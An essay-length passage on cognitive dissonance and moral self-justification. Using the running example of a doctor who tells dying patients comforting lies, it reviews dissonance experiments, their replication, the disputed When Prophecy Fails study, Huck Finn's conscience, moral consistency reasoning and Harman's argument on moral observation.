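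A person can also add a justification. Festinger's smoker could read about deaths in car accidents until smoking seems a minor risk. The doctor could remind herself that she often stays late to sit with frightened patients. This may be true and admirable, but it has no bearing on whether she should lie to them.

People can also deny the facts. The smoker might eagerly read any criticism of the research on smoking, and the doctor might tell herself that her patients don't really believe her, or that they would have spent their last months the same way if they had known. She could check these claims by asking patients and their families, but she now has a motive not to.

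Festinger also thought that people choose surroundings that suit what they already do. A habitually hostile man may spend his time with people who provoke hostility, and the doctor could move to a ward where everyone lies to patients. Finally, people avoid situations they expect to cause dissonance. If the doctor stops meeting bereaved families, she will feel less discomfort but also lose the information they could have given her.

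### Paid to tell a lie

The most famous dissonance experiment was about lying. Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford University and gave them an hour of deliberately dull work. Each man spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

The experimenter then told some of the men that his usual assistant was unavailable, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The next participant was a woman who worked for the researchers. She mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men assured her that it was very interesting. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group each man was in asked all of them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

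| Group (20 men in each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |

The men who lied for $1 rated the tasks significantly higher than either other group did. Festinger and Carlsmith explain that $20 gave a man a good reason for having lied, while $1 was barely enough to make him do it. A man with so little justification could feel better by persuading himself that the tasks had been fairly interesting, which would mean he had hardly lied.

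If the doctor reacted the same way, she would come to believe her own exaggerations about the treatments. Her assurances would then be sincere, but her patients would be just as misinformed.

Festinger and Carlsmith left 11 men out of their analysis, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had become suspicious or refused the job. But two men in the $1 group had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to call it fun, and another had asked for her phone number so that he could explain things to her later. These three responded to the conflict by telling the truth or planning to, which would most help the doctor's patients. Because they were excluded, the published averages cover only men who kept to the lie.

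### The 2024 replication

Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. They asked participants to write an essay in favour of something they opposed, reminding some that they could decline and simply telling others to begin. In theory, people who felt they had chosen to write the essay could not blame anyone else for it, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. A 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, 2.4 standard deviations, but it had only ten people in each group.

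In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of the universities, two groups wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that would decide the matter. One group could refuse, and the other was told to start writing. A third group, which could also refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most students had given their opinion of the fee increase about two weeks earlier.

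| Average result | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, told to write | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Supported the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

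Students who felt freer to refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who felt less free, so the experiment failed to reproduce the main effect. But students who argued for the policy came to support it about 0.3 standard deviations more than those who wrote on a neutral topic. They also reported more discomfort and conflict.

This combination fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency itself causes dissonance, but the students might have found some of their own arguments convincing. The results also give no sign that discomfort caused the change. Among students who had argued for the policy and were free to refuse, those who felt more conflicted supported it less. This may be because students described their feelings only after giving their opinions, so those who had already changed their minds might have remembered less conflict. But if people can talk themselves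 into a view without discomfort, the doctor could too. Years of thinking up reasons for her patients to be hopeful might persuade her that the reasons are good.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) respond to critics of the replication in *When Replication Fails*. Some critics noted that students in the group told to write still felt moderately free to refuse, so perhaps both groups experienced dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues agree that this is possible, but they found nine earlier studies in which the equivalent group felt even freer and the researchers still claimed support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. This is only a correlation, however. Students with strong opinions might feel less free to argue against them and also be less likely to give them up.

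Sleegers and colleagues' survey of 104 studies suggests that the earlier evidence for dissonance theory is much weaker than it looks. The earlier experiments had a median of 13.5 people per group, and none had more than 70. A study would need about 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the theory, because they tested only one kind of experiment. They also didn't repeat the 1959 study, in which men lied to someone in person.

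### When the flood did not come

Historical work has also damaged the theory's best-known case study. In 1954, Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when the flood did not come, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. They said that the believers, who had previously avoided publicity, then began seeking converts.

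In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that this account is largely false, and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. According to Kelly, the group sought converts well before December, and one leading member sent out two press releases that summer and autumn. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, her group soon dissolved and recruiting stopped. Kelly also reports that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study. If so, the researchers helped cause the behaviour they claimed to observe.

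Kelly notes that studies of other religious groups also generally did not find the pattern. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, and Jehovah's Witnesses put less effort into winning converts after their predictions failed. He argues that researchers have overestimated how often movements survive such failures, partly because groups that collapse are harder to study.

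A comment in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* jokingly suggests that Kelly's findings make Festinger's team a better example of dissonance theory than Martin's followers were, because the team responded to the failure of its own prediction by campaigning for it. But Kelly accuses the team of knowingly misleading readers, and people who know they are lying have not deceived themselves. The comment also illustrates Sleegers and colleagues' worry that if giving up a belief and clinging to it both count as reducing dissonance, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

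If Kelly is right, Martin's followers learned from experience better than psychology students have been taught they did. But their prophecy was for a specific date, so by the next morning anyone could see that it was false. The doctor's belief that her lies are kind doesn't lead to any prediction that is as easy to check.

### Meat eaters and the minds of animals

Many people enjoy eating meat but don't want to hurt creatures that can suffer. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian and colleagues tested whether people reduce this conflict by attributing lesser mental capacities to animals.

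In the first study, people attributed fewer mental capacities to the animals they thought suitable to eat. This is only a correlation, and people may choose to eat animals that they already believe have simpler minds. In the second, meat eaters attributed less mind to an animal when they read that it would be slaughtered for food than when they read that it would live on a farm. In the third, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less mind to food animals than people who expected to eat fruit, and attributing less mind was associated with feeling less bad.

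What a person plans to eat doesn't affect what a cow can feel, so if expecting to eat beef lowers someone's estimate of a cow's mental capacities, the change can't be a response to evidence about cows. The participants could also keep the principle that it is wrong to hurt creatures with minds, because they changed a factual belief they needed to apply it. As a result, someone who asked only about their moral principles would find nothing wrong.

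FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of a meat eater named Paul who convinces himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals. Farms differ in how they treat animals, so Paul could be right about some of them. But if he started believing it because it let him enjoy his dinner, he would probably have believed it about a farm that did harm its animals too.

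### Habits that keep the conscience quiet

The speeding driver's excuse was an example of moral disengagement. Bandura thought people usually behave decently partly because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. Disengagement lets them keep their moral standards without condemning themselves for breaking them. He described eight ways of doing this, and the doctor could use any of them.

| Form of disengagement | What the doctor might tell herself |
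|---|---|
| Moral justification | I'm protecting him from despair. |
| Mild language | I was managing his expectations. |
| Favourable comparison | My old professor told patients nothing at all. |
| Shifting responsibility | His wife asked me not to tell him. |
| Spreading responsibility | Everyone on the team said the same thing. |
| Playing down the consequences | It made no difference in the end. |
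| Dehumanising the victim | The pancreas in bed six wouldn't understand. |
| Blaming the victim | He could have asked me directly. |

In a 1975 experiment, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked students to punish groups of people for poor decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. Students chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group as animal-like than after hearing it described as perceptive and understanding. They also chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for how strong the shocks were.

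Many ways of reducing dissonance begin after a person feels uncomfortable, but habitual disengagement can prevent the discomfort from arising. A new doctor might lie awake after first giving a patient false reassurance, searching for an excuse. After twenty years of practice, she might have the excuse ready before she sees the patient.

Some of these excuses are sometimes true. A patient may have asked his wife to handle the bad news, which gives the doctor a good reason not to press it on him. The doctor could test an excuse by asking whether she would accept it from her own oncologist, which applies Railton's requirement of impartiality. She could also check the facts behind it. If her excuse is that a patient could have asked, she should know whether her patients do ask and what she tells them when they do.

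### When people change what they do

The best evidence that dissonance can improve behaviour comes from experiments on hypocrisy. In *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994), Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues studied 72 sexually active students who mostly agreed that condoms were a good idea but did not always use them. Some students recorded a video, supposedly for a school programme, that urged teenagers to use condoms. Some also recalled times they had failed to use one. The researchers then paid the participants and left them alone with a chance to buy condoms cheaply.

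| What the student did | Bought condoms |
|---|---|
| Made the video and recalled past failures | 83% |
| Made the video only | 33% |
| Recalled past failures only | 50% |
| Neither, but received the same information | 44% |

Neither preaching nor remembering was enough on its own. The students who did both had just told other people to follow a standard and then noticed that they were breaking it. The percentages are imprecise because each group had about 18 people, and buying condoms doesn't show that the students used them.

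In *When Exemplification Fails* (1997), Stone and colleagues used the same procedure to test whether students would accept a different good deed as a substitute. When the only option was donating to a homeless shelter, 83% donated. When students could either donate or buy condoms, 78% bought condoms and only 13% donated. People apparently preferred to deal with the hypocrisy directly, but most would do something unrelated if they had no other option. The doctor who stays late with her patients after lying to them may likewise be doing a good deed that doesn't address the lie.

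These students changed their behaviour, whereas the men in 1959 changed their opinions, plausibly because people change whatever is easiest to change. The men had already told their lie and had no obvious way to take it back, but their opinion of an hour with spools and pegs mattered little to them. The students had just endorsed safe sex on camera, so it would have been awkward to decide that it was unimportant, and they could change their own conduct within minutes. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and no study described here varied all of these conditions together.

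A hospital could apply the idea by asking doctors to record a talk for students about honesty, privately list the patients they had misled, and then arrange to talk with those still alive. If the explanation is correct, the last step would matter a great deal, because a doctor who sees no way to make amends has more reason to look for an excuse. But the same method could promote a bad standard. Doctors who recorded a talk about shielding patients from bad news, and then listed the times they had been blunt, might lie more afterward.

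### Dissonance as a prediction error

Kaaronen uses predictive processing to explain why people respond to dissonance in such different ways. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its prediction errors. It can do this by revising the prediction, acting to make the prediction come true, seeking out information that fits it, or treating the error as noise. Kaaronen points out that these closely match Festinger's ways of reducing dissonance.

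On his account, dissonance is always a prediction error, but most prediction errors are too minor to cause dissonance. Someone who sets out for a picnic and feels a raindrop just revises her belief that the day will be dry. She starts to feel uncomfortable when "it is raining" conflicts with something more general, such as her view of herself as a person who avoids rain. When the doctor hears herself say something false, this conflicts with an even more general expectation, that she will be honest.

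Predictive processing also has a place for how much people trust new evidence. In a simple version, the learning rate in the earlier equation depends on reliability:

learning rate = reliability of new evidence / (reliability of new evidence + reliability of existing belief)

Suppose the doctor thinks that patients who hear comforting lies spend their last months well, and rates those months 8 out of 10. A widow tells her that her husband's last months were a 2. If the doctor considers her own belief four times as reliable as the widow's report, her learning rate is 0.2 and her estimate falls to 6.8. If she decides that grief has distorted the widow's memory, and considers her own belief 99 times as reliable, her learning rate is 0.01 and the same report lowers her estimate only to 7.94.

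Kaaronen argues that this resistance can be useful because it prevents overfitting, or adapting a belief too closely to a few passing events. Suppose a policy's results alternate between 9 and 1, averaging 5. A doctor who starts with an estimate of 5 and a learning rate of 0.9 would change her estimate to 8.6, then 1.8, then 8.3, and might reverse her policy after every patient. With a rate of 0.1, her estimates would be 5.4, 5.0 and 5.4. People who ignore some of the evidence against their beliefs may therefore act more sensibly over time than people who respond to all of it.

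He admits that the same tendency can protect false beliefs, and gives climate denial as an example. He also borrows a case in which Jill expects Jack to be angry, looks for signs of anger in his face, finds them and becomes more certain. People can save a general belief by inventing a separate explanation for each thing that contradicts it. The doctor might decide that one patient was already depressed, another had a difficult family and a third misheard her. Each explanation could be reasonable, but if she always finds one, no patient could change her mind. Kaaronen himself illustrates this process with the story of Dorothy Martin's followers, which Kelly has since questioned.

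Kaaronen's article is theoretical, so it shows only that dissonance could work this way. The account also implies that people stop feeling dissonance about whatever they have come to expect of themselves. A doctor who has long accepted that she lies to patients makes no prediction error when she lies to another.

Kaaronen argues that the failures occur partly because institutions such as science now separate signal from noise before information reaches people. It is often wise to discount a single odd event, but it is a mistake to discount a finding that researchers have already checked against thousands of cases. The doctor may have good reason to keep her policy despite one angry widow. If her hospital had followed 2,000 misled patients and found that they fared worse than patients who heard the truth, she would need a much better reason to dismiss the result, though it might make her just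 as uncomfortable.

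## Whether dissonance and guilt point toward the moral error

The doctor's unease about a lie gives her a reason to change either her behavior or her beliefs, but it would feel the same whether her mistake was telling the lie or believing that such lies are wrong. A colleague who grew up thinking that doctors should always shield patients from bad news might feel just as uneasy after telling a patient the truth.

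People can also have terrible moral beliefs and feel no conflict. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) gives the example of Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who thought God justly condemns people to eternal torment. Edwards argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. He added that the saved would rejoice at seeing the damned suffer. Bennett finds little sign that this troubled Edwards, although a preacher's writings are limited evidence of what he felt.

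Others feel the conflict and still choose wrongly. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician blamed on a deep inner division. Himmler called the murder of the Jews a great burden on him, and praised his men for carrying it out while remaining "decent fellows". Whatever caused his illness, he took his discomfort as a sign of how much his duty demanded.

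### What discomfort is worth as evidence

The table applies the odds formula given earlier to two hypothetical people, each with 30 wrong acts among their last 100. One has mostly sound moral standards, and the other grew up with mostly false ones.

| Moral standards | Discomfort after wrong acts | Discomfort after right acts | Chance an act was wrong if she feels discomfort | Chance it was wrong if she feels none |
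|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | 60% (18 of 30) | 40% (28 of 70) | 39% (18 of 46) | 22% (12 of 54) |
| Mostly false | 20% (6 of 30) | 50% (35 of 70) | 15% (6 of 41) | 41% (24 of 59) |

For the first person, discomfort raises the chance that an act was wrong from 30% to about 39%. This is useful but weak evidence, since most of the acts that bother her were right. For the second person, discomfort lowers the chance to about 15%, so she should worry more when her conscience is clear.

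Neither person can tell from the feeling which row she belongs in. If she thought the two rows equally likely, she would expect discomfort after 40% of wrong acts and 45% of right ones. She would then learn almost nothing from feeling uncomfortable, because it would lower her estimate of the probability that she had acted wrongly only from 30% to about 28%.

### Huck Finn on the raft

Bennett's main example is someone who feels guilty about doing the right thing. In Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, where slavery is legal, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel guilty about helping him escape, which he sees as robbing a woman who has never done him any harm. He is horrified when Jim says that he will save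 up to buy his wife and children out of slavery, and will arrange to steal the children if their owner won't sell them.

Huck decides to go ashore and report Jim, and immediately feels "easy, and happy, and light as a feather". Under the simple learning rule, this relief would reward the decision to betray a friend. But as Huck paddles away, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't, and says Jim is white.

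Huck goes back to the raft feeling that he has done wrong, but decides he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up. If he is right, the same feeling would follow either act, so by the test for a reliable signal it isn't evidence against what he did. Huck goes further, giving up on trying to do right and resolving to do whatever comes handiest.

Bennett interprets the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All the reasons Huck can think of favour turning Jim in, and against them he has only his feelings for his friend. Huck does the right thing through what he takes to be weakness. Bennett thinks Huck's mistake was to reject morality altogether instead of revising his principles in light of his sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen revised his principles in something like this way. He began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. In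 one poem he describes watching a man die in a gas attack and rejects the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

However, Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. If a sick child screams and clings to his mother when a doctor tries to examine him, she may be wrong to give in to her pity. He gives examples in which principle should yield to sympathy and examples in which it should not, but no general way of telling them apart. Anyone who uses sympathy to correct her principles therefore still has to decide which of the two is mistaken.

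*Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020) discusses the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's reply that Huck was responding to a moral reason without realising it. During their journey, Huck constantly sees evidence that Jim is a person just like him, though he never thinks about it. In Arpaly's view, Huck can't hand Jim over because he has come to perceive him as a person, and Jim's personhood is what makes handing him over wrong. She contrasts this with a Jewish extremist who wants to kill a woman and spares her only because she is Jewish. He does the right thing, but for a reason unrelated to why killing her would be wrong.

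If Arpaly is right, Huck's guilt came from false principles he had learned at home, while his sick feeling came from what he had learned about Jim. The sick feeling was a good guide, even though Huck took it for weakness.

Clarke objects that this doesn't fit the rest of the novel. In the final chapters, Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. For their own amusement, they leave him there for three weeks, fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck shows no concern about any of this. Even on the raft, he had sympathised with the man who owned Jim's children, not with the children.

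Jim later gives up a chance to escape so that he can stay with Tom, who has been shot. Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside". Clarke thinks this finally relieves Huck's cognitive dissonance. By treating Jim as an exception, Huck can justify helping him and still believe in slavery.

Clarke suggests that on the raft, Huck had noticed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other enslaved people. This explains Huck's refusal to betray Jim as well as Arpaly's account does, and it explains his later cruelty better. Arpaly could answer that Huck recognised Jim as a person and then stopped seeing him as one, as people sometimes do. We can't learn from a novel how often either happens. But the dispute shows why it is hard to learn from a feeling like Huck's. He could not tell what had caused it, and the two explanations lead to very different conclusions about slavery.

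### Judging like cases alike

Huck never compared Jim's children with white children whose father wanted them back. If he had, he would have been using what the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call moral consistency reasoning. In this reasoning, a person notices that she has judged two similar cases differently, and then either revises one judgment or looks for a morally relevant difference between the cases. She learns more from this than from general unease, because she knows which two judgments conflict.

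Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains the method using Campbell and Kumar's own example, which is a true story. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family began to nurse him, but the Nazis would murder them all if they found out. The mother reluctantly said that they had to surrender him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. In Campbell and Kumar's model, her change of mind would go roughly like this:

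1. She reacts quickly to each case. Her family should surrender Jan, but the family in Oslo should protect Marius.
2. She compares the cases deliberately and looks for a difference that would justify treating the two young men differently. She finds none.
3. She feels the inconsistency as well as noticing it, and this motivates her to resolve it.
4. She asks which judgment is harder to defend. The thought of sacrificing Marius repels her, so she gives up the judgment about Jan.

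She might instead have proposed a new difference at the fourth step, for example that her own village was full of children whom the Nazis might kill. Marius could then test this difference in a fifth step by asking her to imagine that the family in Oslo also had young neighbours, and she would start again.

Peter Singer's argument about famine uses a conflict between two common judgments. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, but many also think they may buy luxuries when the money could feed a starving child abroad. Someone might defend the difference by saying that many other people could help the starving child. Singer responds by imagining bystanders at the pond who do nothing. If the rescuer still has to save the drowning child, the presence of other potential helpers doesn't explain the difference.

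Paulo notes that consistency is a minimum condition for truth, because if two moral judgments contradict each other, at least one is false. Judgments about different cases contradict each other only if the cases are alike in every relevant way. The search for a relevant difference is therefore important, because someone who overlooks one could use the method carefully and still abandon a true belief.

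Consistency reasoning still doesn't guarantee that people will give up the false judgment. Suppose that a family should either protect or surrender the fugitive in each case. The mother is 95% sure that a family should protect Marius and 70% sure that hers should surrender Jan, and at first she treats these as separate questions. The probability that families should protect both men is then 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%, and the probability that they should surrender both is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%. Once she decides that the cases are alike, only these two possibilities remain, and her confidence that she should protect Jan rises from 30% to about 89%.

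Now suppose another mother is 95% sure that families should surrender fugitives like Jan, and only 70% sure that they should protect Marius. The same reasoning leaves her about 89% sure that a family should surrender her own son. Each mother has sensibly revised the belief she held less firmly, but doing so leads toward the truth only if people tend to be surer of their true moral beliefs than of their false ones. Huck, however, was much surer of his false belief that Jim was property than of his true belief that he should help him.

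It isn't obvious that the real mother moved toward the truth. She decided to risk the lives of her whole family and perhaps her neighbours for one man, and a utilitarian might think her first judgment was better. Paulo also suggests that she might not have changed her mind if she hadn't seen Jan as one of her own people.

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May are more optimistic about where this reasoning leads. Someone who thinks it is wrong to support cruelty to dogs may find no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, which seem at least as intelligent and just as able to feel pain. She could restore consistency by deciding that cruelty to dogs is acceptable too, but most people are too sure that it is wrong. Kumar and May think such reasoning also helped people who accepted a gay friend to accept gay people in general, a change that Railton attributes to empathy. Kumar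 and May add that people sometimes avoid this step by making special exceptions, usually on spurious grounds. Huck makes such an exception when he decides that Jim is white inside.

The experimental evidence is thin, as *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) points out. Campbell and Kumar rely on studies in which people judged versions of the trolley problem in different orders. In one study, people judged diverting the trolley about half a point more harshly, on a seven-point scale, if they had first read about pushing someone to his death than if they read about diverting it first. Consistency reasoning is only one of several possible explanations. Small changes might add up if people reason about an issue often and each change lasts, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with moral beliefs.

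Even if these people were reasoning about consistency, the result is still somewhat worrying, because the order in which they read the two stories affected their conclusions, though it has no bearing on whether it is right to divert a trolley.

### What people can learn from their own excuses

When Huck found that he could not report Jim, he could have treated this as evidence and wondered whether Jim was really something a person could own. He would have been rationalising, which means acting first and then working out beliefs and desires that would make the act reasonable. Psychologists usually regard this as a fault, but Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that it is often useful.

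Cushman's simplest example is a baby who crawls to a high ledge and instinctively pulls back. She doesn't believe that heights are dangerous, but she acts as though she did, and if she then adopts that belief, she learns something true. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. The reason she gives herself for pulling back is false, because she acted on instinct, but she can use the belief in her later reasoning. He thinks people can extract information from their habits and social norms in the same way.

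The doctor might notice, for instance, that she always sits down before giving bad news, a habit she picked up from older colleagues without knowing why. She could decide that she does it because patients find it hard to take in bad news from someone standing over them. That was never her reason, but the claim about patients may well be true, and she could then apply it when she speaks to families in corridors.

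Cushman accepts that rationalisation would be harmful if people acted only from sound reasoning or by mistake. Someone who wants biscuits and knows they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake, would make things worse by deciding that the biscuits must be there. Cushman also describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations. People came to prefer the place they thought they had chosen, even though they had made no real choice to learn from.

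Whether an excuse contains anything useful therefore depends on what produced the behaviour. The doctor lies partly out of habit, and she formed the habit because patients thanked her. If she concludes from her own lies that patients need hope more than truth, she is relying on their past gratitude, which was already a poor guide.

Cushman also measures usefulness by biological fitness, which is a different standard from moral truth. In one of his examples, a man shoots someone and infers from having done so that the victim must have threatened his life. An instinct to attack strangers might have helped some of our ancestors survive, and a person who acted on it could "learn" that strangers deserve to be attacked. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. If so, even the practical success of rationalisation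 is not evidence that the beliefs it produces are true.

### Guilt, regret and moral distress

Dissonance can follow from conflicts that have nothing to do with morality. Three related feelings respond to something more specific.

| Feeling | What it responds to | When the doctor might feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | A belief or sense that one has done wrong | She lies to a patient although she thinks patients are owed the truth. |
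| Regret | A wish that one had acted differently or that things had turned out better | She gives an honest prognosis and the patient has a terrible night. |
| Moral distress | Being unable, or feeling unable, to do what one thinks is right | Her head of department forbids her to tell a patient the truth. |

Guilt is more informative than dissonance about where a fault might lie, because it usually concerns a particular act and often a particular person to whom one could apologise. But people feel guilty by their own standards, so guilt can't show whether those standards are right. People can also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Late in *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck feels to blame for something he knows he had no hand in, and compares conscience to a stupid dog that he would like to poison. Bennett calls this a brisk and incurious dismissal. Huck could have asked why he felt guilty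 and whether he had done anything to deserve it.

Regret tracks outcomes more closely, so it has the same weaknesses as evidence. The doctor may regret an honest conversation that went badly and feel no regret about a lie whose harm she never saw. She can also regret that a choice was necessary and still think she chose correctly. Someone who protects Jan and then sees the Nazis kill a neighbour for it would have good reason for regret, but this would not by itself show that she should have surrendered Jan.

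The Embassy of Good Science's *Cognitive dissonance and moral distress* describes moral distress as what someone experiences when she knows what is right but can't, or feels she can't, act on it. For example, a researcher may feel that she has to name her boss as an author on a paper he contributed nothing to. To say that someone "knows" what is right is to assume that she is right. A nurse who believes that dying patients should not hear bad news might be just as distressed by a rule requiring her to disclose it.

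Moral distress usually identifies an obstacle. If nurses on one ward keep reporting distress about the same senior doctor's orders, the hospital has a reason to examine those orders, though it would have to judge them on other grounds. But habitual excuses can reduce distress as they reduce dissonance, so a nurse who no longer feels it may be working under better orders or may have become used to bad ones. The Embassy recommends that people learn to notice their own self-justifications, which could alert the nurse to having become used to bad orders.

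### When inner conflict is more informative

A person can improve the evidence she gets from these feelings without first knowing which of her moral beliefs are false. Accurate factual beliefs help because many false moral judgments depend on factual mistakes. Kumar and Campbell argue that consistency reasoning tends to make people more inclusive when they understand what others are like and how others are treated. Huckleberry Finn, for example, grows up believing that Black people suffer much less than white people do when separated from their families. When he overhears Jim grieving for his wife and children, he decides that Jim cares about them as much as a white man would. He can no longer use that supposed difference to excuse separating Jim from his family.

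Making facts available doesn't ensure that people learn them. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* notes that average scientific knowledge has hardly changed in the last three decades, even though the internet has made scientific information far easier to find. The facts also have to bear on the judgment. Edwards could have known everything about the people around him and still thought they deserved eternal punishment.

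Contact with the people affected can supply both facts and feelings, as it did for Owen in the trenches. Researchers have found that people who have more contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but this may be partly because less prejudiced people seek more contact. Contact can also mislead if it is one-sided. If the doctor met only the families of patients she had lied to, she might feel terrible about lying only because all bereaved families are sad. She would also need to meet the families of patients who had heard the truth, to see whether she felt different.

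People are also more likely to act on a conflict when they can admit a mistake without losing much. Kumar and May describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas church notorious for picketing military funerals and denouncing gay people. She debated with critics on Twitter for years, became friends with some of them, and left the church in 2012. By her own account, their kindness let her lower her guard, but she might never have changed her views without their arguments. This is one person's recollection, and leaving still meant breaking with the church she had grown up in. But she knew people who would not humiliate her for having been wrong, whereas Huck expected people to despise him as an abolitionist just for keeping Jim's secret.

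A hospital could protect the jobs of doctors who report that they misled a patient, which would make it easier for them to admit it. But a doctor who sincerely believed that her lies were kind would not think she had anything to report.

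## Whether any outcome can test a moral claim

Evidence about her patients might change that doctor's mind. Suppose her hospital follows everyone she has misled and finds that they felt calmer for a week or two, then became more distressed than patients who had heard the truth. Until now, she has defended her lies like this:

1. Comforting lies help patients.
2. It is permissible to deceive people when doing so helps them.
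3. Therefore, it is permissible to tell patients comforting lies.

The findings are strong evidence against the first premise, a factual claim her argument depends on. They don't contradict the second premise, the moral principle that it is fine to deceive people when it helps them, because the hospital has learned only that her lies didn't help. She could stop lying to patients and still hold that principle. A colleague who believes that deception wrongs people even when it helps them would reject it whatever the hospital found.

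People often still disagree about a moral question after they agree about the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both believe that the death penalty doesn't deter crime. One of them may still support it because he thinks certain crimes deserve it. A study of murder rates could refute an argument from deterrence, but his support doesn't depend on deterrence.

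Facts can still weaken a person's reasons for accepting a principle. Perhaps the doctor came to believe that kind deception is permissible because her family hid a diagnosis from her grandmother, who seemed to die contented. If she then finds a diary showing that her grandmother had guessed the truth and felt unable to talk to anyone about it, she loses the example that convinced her. She now has less reason to believe the principle, though the diary doesn't show that it is false. Philosophers disagree about whether any observation could count against the principle more directly.

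### Harman's cat and the physicist's proton

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asks whether people can test moral principles as scientists test theories. He starts with the principle that one should always choose to have five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. A doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others, and it seems right to save the five. But suppose five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man has come in for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor should cut him up and share out his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, so the principle seems to have failed a test.

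However, this test only compares the principle with people's feelings about an imaginary case. Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also do real ones, and Harman asks whether ethics has an equivalent.

Harman accepts that people can, in one sense, observe wrongness. Someone who turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it can see that this is wrong without working it out. Seeing it this way requires moral beliefs, but Harman doesn't count that as a defect, because all observation depends on background beliefs. Nobody could see that children are pouring petrol on a cat without knowing what children, cats and petrol are.

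Harman argues that the two cases differ in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Her training is part of the reason she thinks this, but the best explanation also includes a real proton that caused the trail. If her training alone explained her thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. When an observer sees children burning a cat and thinks they are doing wrong, their act and his moral outlook seem to explain his thought completely, so Harman sees no need to add that the act really is wrong.

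A moral principle, such as that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, might explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman argues that it doesn't explain why anyone *thinks* so. Even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true.

Harman also compares morality with mathematics. Numbers don't cause anything either, but scientists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it. He thinks explanations of observations never need purely moral assumptions.

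His argument applies to the doctor. When a widow describes her husband's last weeks, the doctor may suddenly think, "I wronged him." The widow's words and the doctor's upbringing seem enough to explain this thought. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) makes a similar point about moral views in general, which often look more like products of private interest, culture or biology than recognition of independent moral facts.

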